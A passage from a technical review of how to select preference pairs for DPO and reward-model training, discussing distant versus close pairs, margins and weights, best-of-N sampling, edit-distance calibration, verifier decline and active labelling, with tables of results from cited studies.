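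The same Llama model satisfied 83.1% of the constraints on SysBench when trained with this method, compared with 80.6% when trained with standard DPO. The method requires constraints that have a clear opposite, so it would be hard to apply to a request for a kind or interesting answer.

Sun, Shen and Ton propose comparing responses to different prompts. A model may respond well to one prompt and badly to another, so these pairs tend to have larger reward gaps than pairs from the same prompt. If average rewards vary between prompts as much as individual rewards vary within a prompt, the variance of the gap doubles. In their special case, that would raise the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%.

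In one set of experiments, comparing responses across prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The improvement was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar, and it nearly disappeared when the within-prompt pairs consisted of the best and worst of ten responses.

A reward model again supplied the labels in these experiments. People may find it much harder to say whether a recipe is better than an answer about tax law. The approach also doesn't work with standard DPO, because the term Z(x) cancels only when both outputs answer the same prompt.

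### Can a model still learn from distant pairs?

The main objection to distant pairs is that the model may already order them correctly. The slope of the loss is then close to zero, so these pairs have almost no effect on training. Fan and colleagues show that this happens sooner when β is large. SimPO's implicit reward is β times the average log-probability of an output's tokens. If this average is 0.5 higher for the chosen output and the target margin is zero, the pair's weight is 0.076 when β is 5 and 0.007 when β is 10.

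But the slope depends on the trained model's implicit rewards, and a pair that a judge considers distant can be close in implicit reward. A–G starts with the same slope as C–D, and its slope becomes steeper if the model comes to assign a higher implicit reward to G than to A. Distant pairs that the model gets wrong are especially useful because their labels are reliable and their slopes are large.

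In practice, few pairs may be far apart in implicit reward. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, measured the implicit reward gaps of a Mistral model trained with SimPO on UltraFeedback and found that most were close to zero. This is a single model and dataset, but it suggests that many pairs still had considerable weight.

The objection becomes stronger as training continues. The pair A–G loses most of its weight once the model has learned to separate the two outputs, and further passes over it waste computing time. A developer can check for this by measuring the implicit reward gaps during training, which requires no new labels.

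### Weighting pairs instead of discarding them

A cut-off counts a pair just above it in full but discards one just below it. A developer can instead keep every pair and make the loss depend on the size of the gap.

Chen, Lin and colleagues do this for whole groups of images. When DPO uses all pairs, each output's wins minus losses set its first push. They replace this count with a standardised score, which is the output's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The table applies this to the example, assuming the judge's scores match the hidden rewards.

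| Output | Wins minus losses in the 18 pairs | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | +1.41 |
| B | +4 | +0.85 |
| C | +2 | +0.56 |
| D | 0 | +0.28 |
| E | −4 | −0.56 |
| F | −4 | −0.85 |
| G | −4 | −1.69 |

The standardised scores give D a small push upwards and push G down three times as hard as E. In the experiment with four images per prompt, this method did better than training on the largest-gap pairs alone and better than a version that weighted the images only by rank. At least in this experiment, the close pairs did not have to be removed once the loss accounted for the gaps.

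A developer can also add a margin m to the loss for each pair:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The model then has to score the chosen output higher by more than m before the loss becomes small. With a margin of 3, the loss on A–G would have a slope of 0.076 for a reward model that has recovered the hidden rewards, compared with 0.004 without a margin. This partly answers the objection that distant pairs stop contributing. However, the margin also distorts the spacing of the learned rewards. If a developer fitted each pair separately with this margin and many labels, the score gap between C and D would be about 2.6 instead of 0.5, and the gap between A and G about 8.5 instead of 5.5. Huang and colleagues use a small margin of 0.05 for every constraint on which the two responses differ.

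Multiplying the loss by a weight avoids this particular distortion. It changes how much a pair counts but not which reward difference fits that pair best, provided the weight doesn't depend on which output the annotator chose. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, start from the weight

1 + λ × (the pair's reward gap / the average gap in the batch)

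where λ controls how much the gaps matter. If λ is 1 and the batch contains only the 18 pairs of the example, C–D has a weight of 1.2 and A–G a weight of 3.2.

Zhang and colleagues also add the reversed version of every pair with a weight of 1. This stops the model from separating two outputs without limit and allows a wider separation when the reward gap is larger. They trained neural networks on problems such as choosing which stops to visit on a route of limited length, and the weighted loss consistently gave better solutions than the unweighted one. A program calculated the exact value of every solution, so the improvement can't come from avoiding wrong labels. Large gaps seem useful in themselves when the aim is to find much better solutions.

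These methods need numerical scores, which people often give inconsistently. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ask annotators the simpler question of which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might judge that A beats G by more than C beats D. The model's current implicit reward gap between C and D then becomes the margin for A over G. The researchers hold this margin fixed during each update, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by ranking D above C.

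The first test of the idea used UltraFeedback, with labels derived from its existing scores. One version compared every preference with two weaker ones, so that weak and strong preferences were equally represented. The other drew preferences at random and labelled the stronger one, so strong preferences appeared more often as training examples. A reward model from the UltraFeedback project compared each trained model's responses with those from standard DPO.

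| Method | Test pairs ordered correctly | Win rate against standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margin equal to the score gap | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Loss multiplied by the score gap | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Preference-over-preference labels, equal representation | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Preference-over-preference labels, random selection | 71.1% | 62.4% |

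Equal representation gave by far the highest accuracy on test pairs, mainly because the model ordered more of the weak preferences correctly, but random selection led to better responses. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the model trained with equal representation fitted noisy weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. A developer who judges a selection rule only by accuracy on test pairs could therefore choose the worse language model.

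Random selection kept its advantage when GPT-4.1-mini labelled a sample of 5,000 preferences. The resulting model won 65% of comparisons with standard DPO, compared with 58% for the model trained with margins based on the original scores.

Sun, Wu and colleagues set each pair's margin from the trained model's implicit reward gap, so they need no additional labels. Pairs that the model already separates clearly get a larger margin, and ambiguous pairs get a smaller one. The researchers show that this works roughly like label smoothing, which treats each label as having some chance of being wrong, with a higher chance for ambiguous pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of responses to 805 instructions, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Qwen model from 34.1% with SimPO to 39.0%. The training pairs already consisted of the best and worst of five responses, so weighting can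 help even after a developer has selected distant pairs. One risk is that if the model wrongly gives A and G equal rewards, A–G gets a small margin although its label is very reliable.

A developer who has only the partial ranking could give all cross-group pairs a larger margin than pairs of acceptable outputs. This is easy, but D–E would then have a larger margin than A–D despite its smaller gap in hidden reward. To correct such cases, the developer could ask the annotator whether A beats D by more than D beats E. The annotator has already read all three outputs, so the question should take little time.

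## When the most distant pair is not the best one to train on

Several of the experiments that favoured distant pairs sampled only four to ten outputs per prompt. The best and worst of so few outputs are fairly ordinary. If a developer samples hundreds, the best and worst are extreme, and training on that pair can give a worse model than training on a closer pair.

### What happens as the number of samples grows

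Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested pairing the best output with the worst, using up to 400 outputs per prompt. They used two versions of both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B: one they had fine-tuned themselves and the developer's instruction-tuned version. Each model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers. They then trained the model with DPO on one pair per prompt.

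The table gives the results of the instruction-tuned Llama on AlpacaEval 2. The middle column is an estimate that assumes the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Outputs per prompt | Average gap between best and worst, in standard deviations | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 5.5 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.0% |

The model won 23.8% of comparisons before DPO, and every version of the training raised that rate substantially. But extra samples stopped helping after 20 and then made the results worse. The instruction-tuned Mistral also improved slightly before it declined, while the fine-tuned Llama fluctuated without a clear trend.

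These results are consistent with the experiment with four images per prompt, in which training on the widest pair produced the best model. By the same estimate, the best and worst of four images are only about 2.1 standard deviations apart, a range in which wider gaps still help.

### Rejecting an ordinary bad output

To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 outputs per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They picked seven outputs: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to μ + 2σ, μ + σ, μ, μ − σ and μ − 2σ. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained each of the four models on every dataset.

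Suppose a developer samples 200 outputs for the example prompt, including A to G, and a judge's scores match the hidden rewards. The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. W, X, Y and Z are four of the new outputs.

| Point | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 4.6 | W |
| μ + 2σ | 3.5 | X |
| μ + σ | 2.0 | B |
| μ | 0.5 | Y |
| μ − σ | −1.0 | F |
| μ − 2σ | −2.5 | G |
| Lowest | −3.6 | Z |

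Pairing the best output with the worst gives W and Z, whose scores are 8.2 apart. The pairing that did best in most of the experiments uses the output at μ + 2σ as the chosen one and the output at μ − 2σ as the rejected one, which here are X and G, 6.0 apart. In a normal distribution, about five of the 200 outputs would score below G.

With only the original seven outputs, the rule selects the same pair as best-versus-worst. Their standard deviation is 1.8, so μ − 2σ is −3.0, which is lower than any of the scores. The output closest to it is G, the worst, and the output closest to μ + 2σ is A, the best.

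Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 400 outputs per prompt for the instruction-tuned Llama. These are its length-adjusted win rates:

| Rejected output | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Pairs of outputs with similar, high scores did worst, but DPO on them still improved the model. When the chosen output has the highest score, rejected outputs anywhere from μ to μ − 2σ work about equally well, although Xiao and colleagues emphasise μ − 2σ as the best position. Performance drops sharply only when the rejected output is the lowest-scoring one.

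Their practical version of the rule also suggests that the exact position of the rejected output isn't critical. It rejects the worst of five random outputs and chooses the best of all n. They describe the worst of five as an effective stand-in for μ − 2σ, but in a normal distribution it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Even so, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama between 100 and 200. That model also improved with more samples when a different reward model, Skywork, supplied the scores, until its results levelled off.

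The gain takes a lot of compute. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts, so sampling 200 outputs for each means generating and scoring 12 million outputs. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the best pairing from 200 outputs reached 48.2%, only 3 points more than pairing the best and worst of five. A developer with a small budget therefore loses little by sampling five outputs and using that simpler pairing.

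### Why the lowest output is a poor choice

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. The widest pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They argue that the gap between the extremes grows with the number of samples, until the loss flattens and the model learns little more from the pair.

A wide gap in ArmoRM's scores doesn't directly flatten the DPO loss, because the loss depends on implicit rewards, not on those scores. The gap may still flatten the loss indirectly if the model learns to separate extreme outputs sooner.

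The size of the gap can't fully explain the results either. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the highest of 400 is about 3σ above the mean and the lowest about 3σ below it. Pairing the highest output with one at μ − 2σ therefore gives about the same gap, 5σ, as pairing one at μ + 2σ with the lowest. But the first pairing reached 49.1% and the second only 39.4%. The lowest outputs themselves seem to be bad training examples.

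The worst of 400 answers may repeat a phrase endlessly, switch language or stop after a few words. A model can learn to tell such an answer from a good one without learning what makes one ordinary answer better than another, which could explain why the training loss was so low.

The model also almost never produces the lowest-scoring outputs. On average, one new output in six scores below the worst of five, but only one in 401 scores below the worst of 400. Making such an answer even less likely hardly changes what users see. But rarity is probably not enough to explain the drop, because only about one output in 44 scores below μ − 2σ, and using outputs at that point as the rejected answers worked well.

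Errors in the scores may contribute too. Selecting the lowest of 400 scores favours outputs the reward model underrates, and selecting the highest favours those it overrates. The order of such a pair is probably still right, but the higher-scored output may not be as good as its score, nor the lower-scored one as bad.

### Differences that the developer did not want to teach

Two outputs can also differ in ways unrelated to quality, such as length, tone or layout. Huang and Goyal (2025) show in *DCRM* how a model can learn these differences instead of differences in quality. They built pairs in which the chosen answer always came from Gemma-2-9B and the rejected one from the weaker Mistral-7B, then trained LLaMA-2-7B on them with DPO.

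The trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, without the length adjustment, fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. Its answers contained more emojis and formatting marks, and five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were parts of emojis. The chosen answers in the training data also had more of these stylistic tokens than the rejected ones. When a reward model determined the winner of each pair instead, about 70% of the chosen answers still came from Gemma, but the win rate rose to 11.5%.

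Something similar happened when Huang and Goyal trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using human solutions as the chosen outputs and the model's own as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model began to write repetitive, nonsensical calculations. It had learned to produce more digits, which were more common in the human solutions.

Huang and Goyal therefore propose a measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), that divides the gap in quality by how much the two outputs differ overall:

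DCRM = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here σ is the logistic function and the reward gap comes from a reward model. The edit distance e is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one output into the other. The term p is the absolute difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities under the reference policy. If one output is 300 tokens longer than the other, e is at least 300, so the measure penalises differences in length as well as wording.

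In the example, suppose A and G differ by 400 tokens and by 100 in log-probability, while A and E differ by 200 tokens and by 50. The reward gap is 5.5 for A–G and 3.5 for A–E, so the values are

A–G: 0.496 / 501 = 0.0010

A–E: 0.471 / 251 = 0.0019

A–E is the better pair by this measure, because it has most of the gap in quality with half of the other differences.

The result depends on the scale of the rewards. With the hidden rewards, σ is nearly flat for both gaps, so the result depends almost entirely on the distances. ArmoRM's scores are much closer together, with average gaps of 0.01 to 0.04 in these datasets. At that size, the numerator is almost proportional to the gap. If all the hidden rewards were a hundred times smaller, A–E would still come first, but its lead would shrink from 89% to 27%. Short outputs also have an advantage, since two short texts can't differ by many tokens.

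A developer builds a training set by calculating DCRM for every possible pair and keeping the pair with the highest value. Huang and Goyal call this best-of-N² pairing. They compared it with choosing the pair with the largest reward gap, using five outputs per prompt from a single model or from each of two models. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Trained model | Source of the outputs | Largest reward gap | Highest DCRM |
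|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | The model itself | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | The model itself | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-2B | The model itself | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B | 23.0% | 26.7% |
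| Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | 24.4% | 26.1% |

The gains are modest, but best-of-N² pairing was never worse on this measure, and it kept most of the gap in quality. For LLaMA-3.2's own outputs, the average reward gap fell by 15%, while the difference in log-probability fell by almost half. There was no improvement for LLaMA-2's own outputs, possibly because they were already very similar.

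Picking the most similar pair without regard to quality doesn't work. When Huang and Goyal removed the reward gap from the formula, LLaMA-2's win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%. Removing either of the two distances had much less effect, so a developer could skip p, which requires running the reference policy on every output.

DCRM also predicts which datasets work better. Across datasets, its average value correlated with the improvement in win rate at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. On MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations, the correlation was only 0.20.

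Even well-chosen pairs contain many unwanted differences. Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the outputs in each of 200 pairs. In the best-versus-worst pairs from LLaMA-3.2's own outputs, only 43% of these differences both concerned qualities such as correctness or helpfulness and favoured the chosen output. Best-of-N² pairing raised this to 45%.

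### Is a better chosen output worth more than a wider gap?

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested separately how the quality gap between the two outputs in a pair and their absolute quality affect DPO. They took responses to each prompt from the model they wanted to train, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, and from a pool of other open models. Llama-3.1-70B scored each response from 0 to 9. They ran DPO on pairs with different scores and tested the results on six benchmarks covering conversation, reasoning, coding and maths.

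In this experiment, gaps of 2 or 3 worked best, and wider gaps did worse than narrower ones. On average, gaps of 2 or 3 beat gaps of 1 by 1.3 points and gaps of 4 or more by 5.4 points. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, they beat the widest gaps by 11.8 points but the narrowest by only 0.2.

A gap of 4 or more means the rejected response scored at most 5. Because the responses came from models of different ability, such pairs may often have combined a strong model's response with a weak model's, which would also differ in style.

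The absolute quality of the chosen response had a larger effect. He and colleagues varied the chosen response's score while keeping the distribution of gaps the same. Training on pairs in which it scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.4 points higher on average, and 17.1 points higher on ArenaHard, than training on pairs in which it scored 6 or less.

This doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen response's quality, because with a fixed gap, a better chosen response comes with a better rejected one. At a gap of 2, a chosen response scoring 8 is paired with a rejected one scoring 6, while a chosen response scoring 5 is paired with one scoring 3. The model may benefit from the good example, from distinguishing between two competent answers, or from both.

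The results of Xiao and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their table of win rates includes pairs with the same gap but different absolute quality. With 400 outputs per prompt, the highest output scores about one standard deviation above μ + 2σ, so using it as the chosen output and raising the rejected output by the same amount keeps the gap constant. For gaps of one, two and four standard deviations, training on the higher pair gave win rates 6.7, 4.5 and 2.4 points lower. For a gap of three, the two win rates were almost equal.

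The two studies may disagree because they cover different ranges of quality. A chosen response that scores 6 or less out of 9 can have serious faults, which training teaches the model to imitate. A chosen output at μ + 2σ is already among the best the model can produce, and a higher score may reflect a reward model error. If so, the chosen output needs to be good, but not necessarily the best available.

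The acceptability threshold already provides part of this protection, since the chosen output is acceptable in all 18 pairs in the example. But D is only barely acceptable. A developer who follows He and colleagues might write a better answer to replace D, or leave out D–E, D–F and D–G, even though D–G has a large gap in hidden reward.

He et al. also added their recommendations one at a time, using 14,000 pairs at each step. Choosing pairs with moderate gaps raised the average score by 0.5 points, and choosing pairs with higher absolute quality raised it by another 1.4. The order of the steps could affect how much each appears to contribute.

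They also calculated, for each prompt, the variance of the scores of five responses from different models. Training on low-variance prompts gave better results than training on high-variance ones. This may be another effect of quality, because five responses with similar scores are often all good.

### Which model wrote the outputs

The outputs in a pair can come from the model being trained or from other models. He et al. got the best results by pairing one of the model's own responses with one from another model and using the scores to decide which was better. This beat using pairs only from other models by 1.4 points and pairs only from the model itself by 2.6.

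The advantage disappeared when the source always gave away the label. The next table shows the average over three benchmarks.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Either source | The other source | 29.4 |
| The model itself | Another model | 23.4 |
| Another model | The model itself | 15.9 |

Before DPO, the model averaged 16.9 on the same benchmarks, so the last arrangement made it slightly worse. He and colleagues suggest that a model can exploit superficial patterns when all the chosen or all the rejected responses come from a single source. The last arrangement also lowers the probability of the model's own answers in every pair.

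Huang and Goyal, by contrast, got better results with pairs from one source than with pairs from two. In their mixed pairs, one model supplied about 70% of the chosen outputs, so its style was a good predictor of the label. Mixing sources seems safer when each source wins about as often as it loses. A developer can check this by counting wins per source before training.

### Route planning, where the scores are exact

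Neither judge errors nor differences in writing style can explain the results in route planning. One part of Fang and colleagues' loss pairs the best valid route with invalid routes, and another pairs it with other valid routes.

They tested each part separately on problems with 50 stops, each with its own time window. The starting model had already learned to plan routes. The table shows how often the trained model found no valid route and how much longer its valid routes were than those of LKH3, a specialised solver.

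| Pairs | Medium problems: no valid route | Hard problems: no valid route | Hard problems: extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best valid against every invalid | 0.29% | 1.74% | 0.64% |
| Best valid against every other valid | 0.30% | 1.91% | 0.62% |
| Both | 0.21% | 1.94% | 0.59% |
| Both, plus the fallback for prompts with no valid route | 0.08% | 1.32% | 0.55% |

The largest difference in the table is between the last two rows, which compare results with and without the fallback. But Fang and colleagues say the fallback was inactive in this experiment because the starting model already produced valid routes. The two rows should therefore be nearly identical, and the difference between them may be mostly chance. The first three rows differ by less, so their differences may also be chance.

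The two kinds of pairs therefore seem about equally useful here. Pairs of valid routes can also teach the model to avoid invalid ones, because raising the probability of the best valid route leaves less probability for all other routes. If the same holds for text, the six pairs among A to D could be as useful as the twelve cross-group pairs, but the experiment doesn't test text.

Fang and colleagues keep the most distant pairs and put more emphasis on invalid routes with a higher penalised cost, which is the route's cost plus a penalty for the constraints it breaks. But they average the loss over these routes, which limits the influence of one extreme failure among many. Averaging is another way to reduce the damage from a broken output when a developer doesn't want to search for an output at μ − 2σ.

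The criterion for ranking the outputs matters more than the choice of pairs. A version that Fang and colleagues describe as ranking routes by cost alone found no valid route for any problem. Another version ranked all routes by penalised cost, without separating valid from invalid ones. It failed on 0.37% of medium problems and 1.49% of hard ones, compared with 0.08% and 1.32% for the standard method. A single score can therefore replace the separation fairly well if it penalises failures enough.

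### When the scores stop separating good from bad

Developers often repeat the process, sampling and scoring new outputs from the improved model to build new pairs. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) describe how scores can become less useful as the model improves. They study verifiers, models that check whether an output meets a requirement, in cases where success depends on meeting two requirements.

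On GSM8K, one verifier checked whether the answer was in the required boxed format. DPO raised the share of outputs in that format from 42% to 98%, and the share that met both requirements from 30% to 65%. The researchers then paired successful outputs with failed ones and measured how often the format verifier scored the successful one higher. This rate fell from 92% to 51%, barely better than guessing.

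The verifier itself had not become worse. It still recognised answers in the wrong format with an accuracy of 99.5%, but almost no failures were of that kind any more. If q is the share of failed outputs that already have the right format, then

pairs ordered correctly = (1 − q) × accuracy on format failures + q × accuracy on other failures

where accuracy means the share of success–failure pairs in the right order. A perfect format verifier can only guess on the second kind of pair, so it orders 1 − q/2 of all pairs correctly. As q rose from 0.16 to 0.96, this limit fell from 92% to 52%.

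The same change affects the choice of outputs. Before DPO, the original scoring system picked a successful output from 16 for 73% of prompts. After DPO, it did so for only 67%, although the share of prompts with at least one successful output had risen from 87% to 93%. If a developer used the post-DPO picks as the chosen outputs in a second round of pairs, about a third would be failures.

A developer who notices the decline might look for a better verifier, but the same test, overall success, can rank a worse one higher. Cieślak and Łubiński show this with a dataset of comments labelled for emotions, where the requirements were no annoyance and no gratitude. A verifier trained to detect annoyance ordered 68% of the relevant pairs correctly, and a mixture of two verifiers 57%. When the test was overall success, the mixture scored 68% and the annoyance verifier 44%. A developer can avoid this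 mistake by testing each verifier on failures of the requirement it is meant to check.

### Pairs for DPO and pairs for a reward model

The experiments by Xiao, He, Huang and their colleagues all used DPO or closely related methods. The same pairs might affect a reward model differently, because it only scores outputs. For instance, training a reward model to give a language model's answers lower scores doesn't directly make the language model less likely to produce them.

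Broken outputs may also be more useful for training a reward model than for DPO. During reinforcement learning, the language model can drift towards strange answers that it used to give very rarely, and the reward model must score them low. In DPO, a pair with such an answer mostly trains the model to avoid something it already avoids. A developer could therefore include some of the lowest-ranked outputs when training a reward model and leave them out for DPO.

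The direct evidence on reward models comes from smaller groups of outputs. Sun, Shen and Ton found that pairs of the best and worst of ten responses trained much better reward models than pairs from the middle. But the best and worst of ten are on average only about 3.1 standard deviations apart, a gap that also worked well for DPO. Their result therefore doesn't show whether training on the best and worst of 400 would make a reward model worse.

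Irrelevant differences such as length are likely to distort what both kinds of model learn, and edit distance takes little enough compute to be worth measuring for both. The log-probability term's role is less clear for a reward model, which has no reference policy of its own.

Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining a verifier only on the improved model's outputs could make it worse at recognising failures that had become rare, even with correct labels, because the data no longer contained enough of them. In a test with electrocardiogram data, the retrained verifiers also accepted more outputs that broke the requirements. Keeping examples of the old failures in the training data prevented the damage. When a developer retrains a reward model on each new round of outputs, it is therefore worth keeping some cross-group pairs from earlier rounds, even after the language model has stopped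 making those mistakes.

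## Choosing pairs before they are labelled

In most of the experiments with distant and close pairs, a judge had already scored the outputs before the researchers chose which pairs to train on. A developer who pays people for judgements must first decide which pairs to send to the annotators, before anyone knows which output they will prefer or how far apart the two are.

The two decisions can require very different amounts of judging. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models. A judge has to assess all 30 responses to find the best and the worst, but only two if a rule picks the pair in advance.

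Choosing pairs before they are labelled avoids the bias that comes from selecting by rank, but the developer may pay for labels that turn out to be uninformative.

### The information in one comparison

Fisher information, used earlier to measure the value of a whole ranking, can also be calculated for a single pair. Suppose each output y has a list of numerical features φ(y), and its reward is a weighted sum of them, r(y) = θ · φ(y). The reward model has to learn the weights θ. For two outputs y and y′, let x = φ(y) − φ(y′) be the difference in features, and let p = σ(θ · x) be the probability that the annotator prefers y.

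If the annotator prefers y, the log-probability of the label has the slope (1 − p)x with respect to the weights. If the annotator prefers y′, the slope is −px. The first case has probability p and the second 1 − p, so the slopes average zero. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope:

p · (1 − p)² xxᵀ + (1 − p) · p² xxᵀ = p(1 − p) xxᵀ

The outer product xxᵀ is a table of the products of every two entries of x, so it reflects both the size and the direction of the feature difference. The total information is the sum of the information from separate comparisons. With many labels, the inverse of this total gives the approximate errors in the learned weights.

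The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label. It is highest, at 0.25, when the annotator is equally likely to prefer either output. For C and D it is 0.235, for D and E 0.149, and for A and G only 0.004. A developer would need about 5,800 labels to estimate the reward difference between A and G as precisely as they could estimate the difference between C and D with 100.

Annotators get C–D wrong more often than any other pair, but we can tell from how often they put D ahead of C that the difference is 0.5 and not 2. One label of A–G is almost enough to tell us which output is better, but it doesn't tell us whether the difference is 4 or 8.

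Careless mistakes strengthen the contrast. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information about the reward difference falls from 0.235 to 0.188 for C–D, but from 0.004 to 0.0003 for A–G. A rare win for G is then much more likely to be a mistake than evidence about the rewards.

### Close rewards or different outputs

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when two outputs have similar rewards, while xxᵀ is larger when their features differ more. These conditions conflict because outputs with very different features often have different rewards too.

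Two simple cases show how much the best choice of pair depends on the features. In the first, every output has a separate score, so the feature difference has the same size for every pair and the information depends only on p(1 − p). In the second, a single feature determines the reward, and the reward model has to learn only that feature's weight. The true weight is 1, so the feature difference equals the reward difference d, and the information is d² · p(1 − p).

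| Pair | Difference in hidden reward | Information with separate scores | Information with one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| D and E | 1.5 | 0.149 | 0.336 |
| B and E | 2.5 | 0.070 | 0.438 |
| A and G | 5.5 | 0.004 | 0.123 |

When each output has its own separate score, the closest pair is best. When the scores depend on a single feature, a pair is most informative if its scores differ by 2.4, where annotators pick the better output 92% of the time, and even A–G is twice as informative as C–D. Real reward models fall between these cases because training on one output also changes the scores of others, but the scores depend on many features.

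In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) therefore recommend pairs with moderate reward differences that also cover a wide range of features. They compare an uninformative pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

To balance the two aims, they use D-optimality, a classical rule from the design of experiments. It selects the set of pairs whose total information has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Suppose the reward depends on accuracy and warmth. If the two outputs in every selected pair differ only in accuracy, the determinant is zero no matter how many pairs there are, because none of them provides information about warmth. The rule therefore avoids collecting the same information repeatedly.

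The calculation requires p, which depends on the weights the developer wants to learn. Shen and colleagues therefore estimate p with the current reward model, collect a batch of labels, retrain the model and repeat. They use the output of the network's last hidden layer as the features.

They tested eight selection methods on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, every method chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from a pool of 20,000, and a stronger reward model labelled the chosen pairs. They then measured how well the trained reward model ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

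D-optimal selection and a version of it that takes earlier labels into account performed best and varied least between runs. Both beat choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcome and choosing those with the largest predicted difference. D-optimal selection worked better in small batches because the reward model's estimates were more up to date.

The most-uncertain rule improved the most when Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. Two responses to the same prompt with nearly equal predicted rewards may be near-copies, whereas responses to different prompts differ in content. The whole method depends on features that capture what people care about. If the features don't represent warmth, for example, the reward model can't learn it from any selection of pairs.

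### Labelling the pairs a model finds hardest

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, chose pairs with a simpler rule that needs no separate reward model. They first trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, using ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO. The model then generated eight responses to each new instruction, which form 28 pairs. The researchers calculated the implicit reward of every response and sent one pair to be labelled, which was either the pair with the smallest reward margin, the pair with the largest, or the first two responses. A reward model called PairRM labelled the pairs in place of human annotators.

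After another round of DPO, the model trained on the smallest margins did best on AlpacaEval 2, and the model trained on the largest margins did worst. The ranking was the same for training sets of different sizes.

Choosing among pairs from different instructions had a similar effect. In a set of 20,000 pairs, adding the 5,000 with the smallest margins to the other 15,000 clearly raised the win rate. Adding the 5,000 with the largest margins to the rest lowered it, so more labels can make the model worse.

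The advantage lasted when Yang and colleagues repeated the process over three rounds, with 5,000 labels in each. The model trained on the pairs with the smallest margins kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined. Using more instructions in the early rounds than in the later ones also seemed slightly better, since the early rounds determine the quality of later responses. As judged by GPT-4, the final win rate was 13.5% when the number of instructions fell from round to round, 13.1% when it stayed constant and 12.1% when it rose.

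### Why small margins and large gaps can both be right

Yang and colleagues measured the gap with the trained model's implicit reward, before any judge had seen the outputs, whereas the experiments in which best-versus-worst pairs worked well measured it with a judge that had already seen them. This difference may explain why the results seem to contradict each other.

A pair can have a small implicit margin but a wide gap in a judge's scores. If the model's implicit rewards are 0.2 for A and 0.1 for G, the smallest-margin rule could select A and G, even though a judge who had scored all seven outputs would select them as the most distant pair.

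A model's implicit reward can disagree with the annotator even when a large margin shows that the model is confident. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the implicit reward agreed with PairRM on 55% of the pairs with the smallest margin in each set of eight, and on only 63% of those with the largest.

The study's costs also leave out the difficulty of annotating each pair, which Yang and colleagues point out can vary. PairRM takes no longer to label a hard pair than an easy one, but human annotators may. If they need twice as long for pairs with small margins, the same budget buys half as many labels.

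*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to label near-ties. They are the most ambiguous pairs, so labels on them are informative. This argument is strongest when the aim is to rank every output correctly. If the aim is to produce good outputs, the size of the reward gap also matters, because confusing C with D lowers the reward by 0.5, while confusing D with E lowers it by 1.5.

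### When predicted gaps work better

Melikidze and colleagues found almost the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found. They trained a reward model on the labels collected so far and updated it after every batch. They used it to predict the reward of each of the 30 responses and how uncertain each prediction was.

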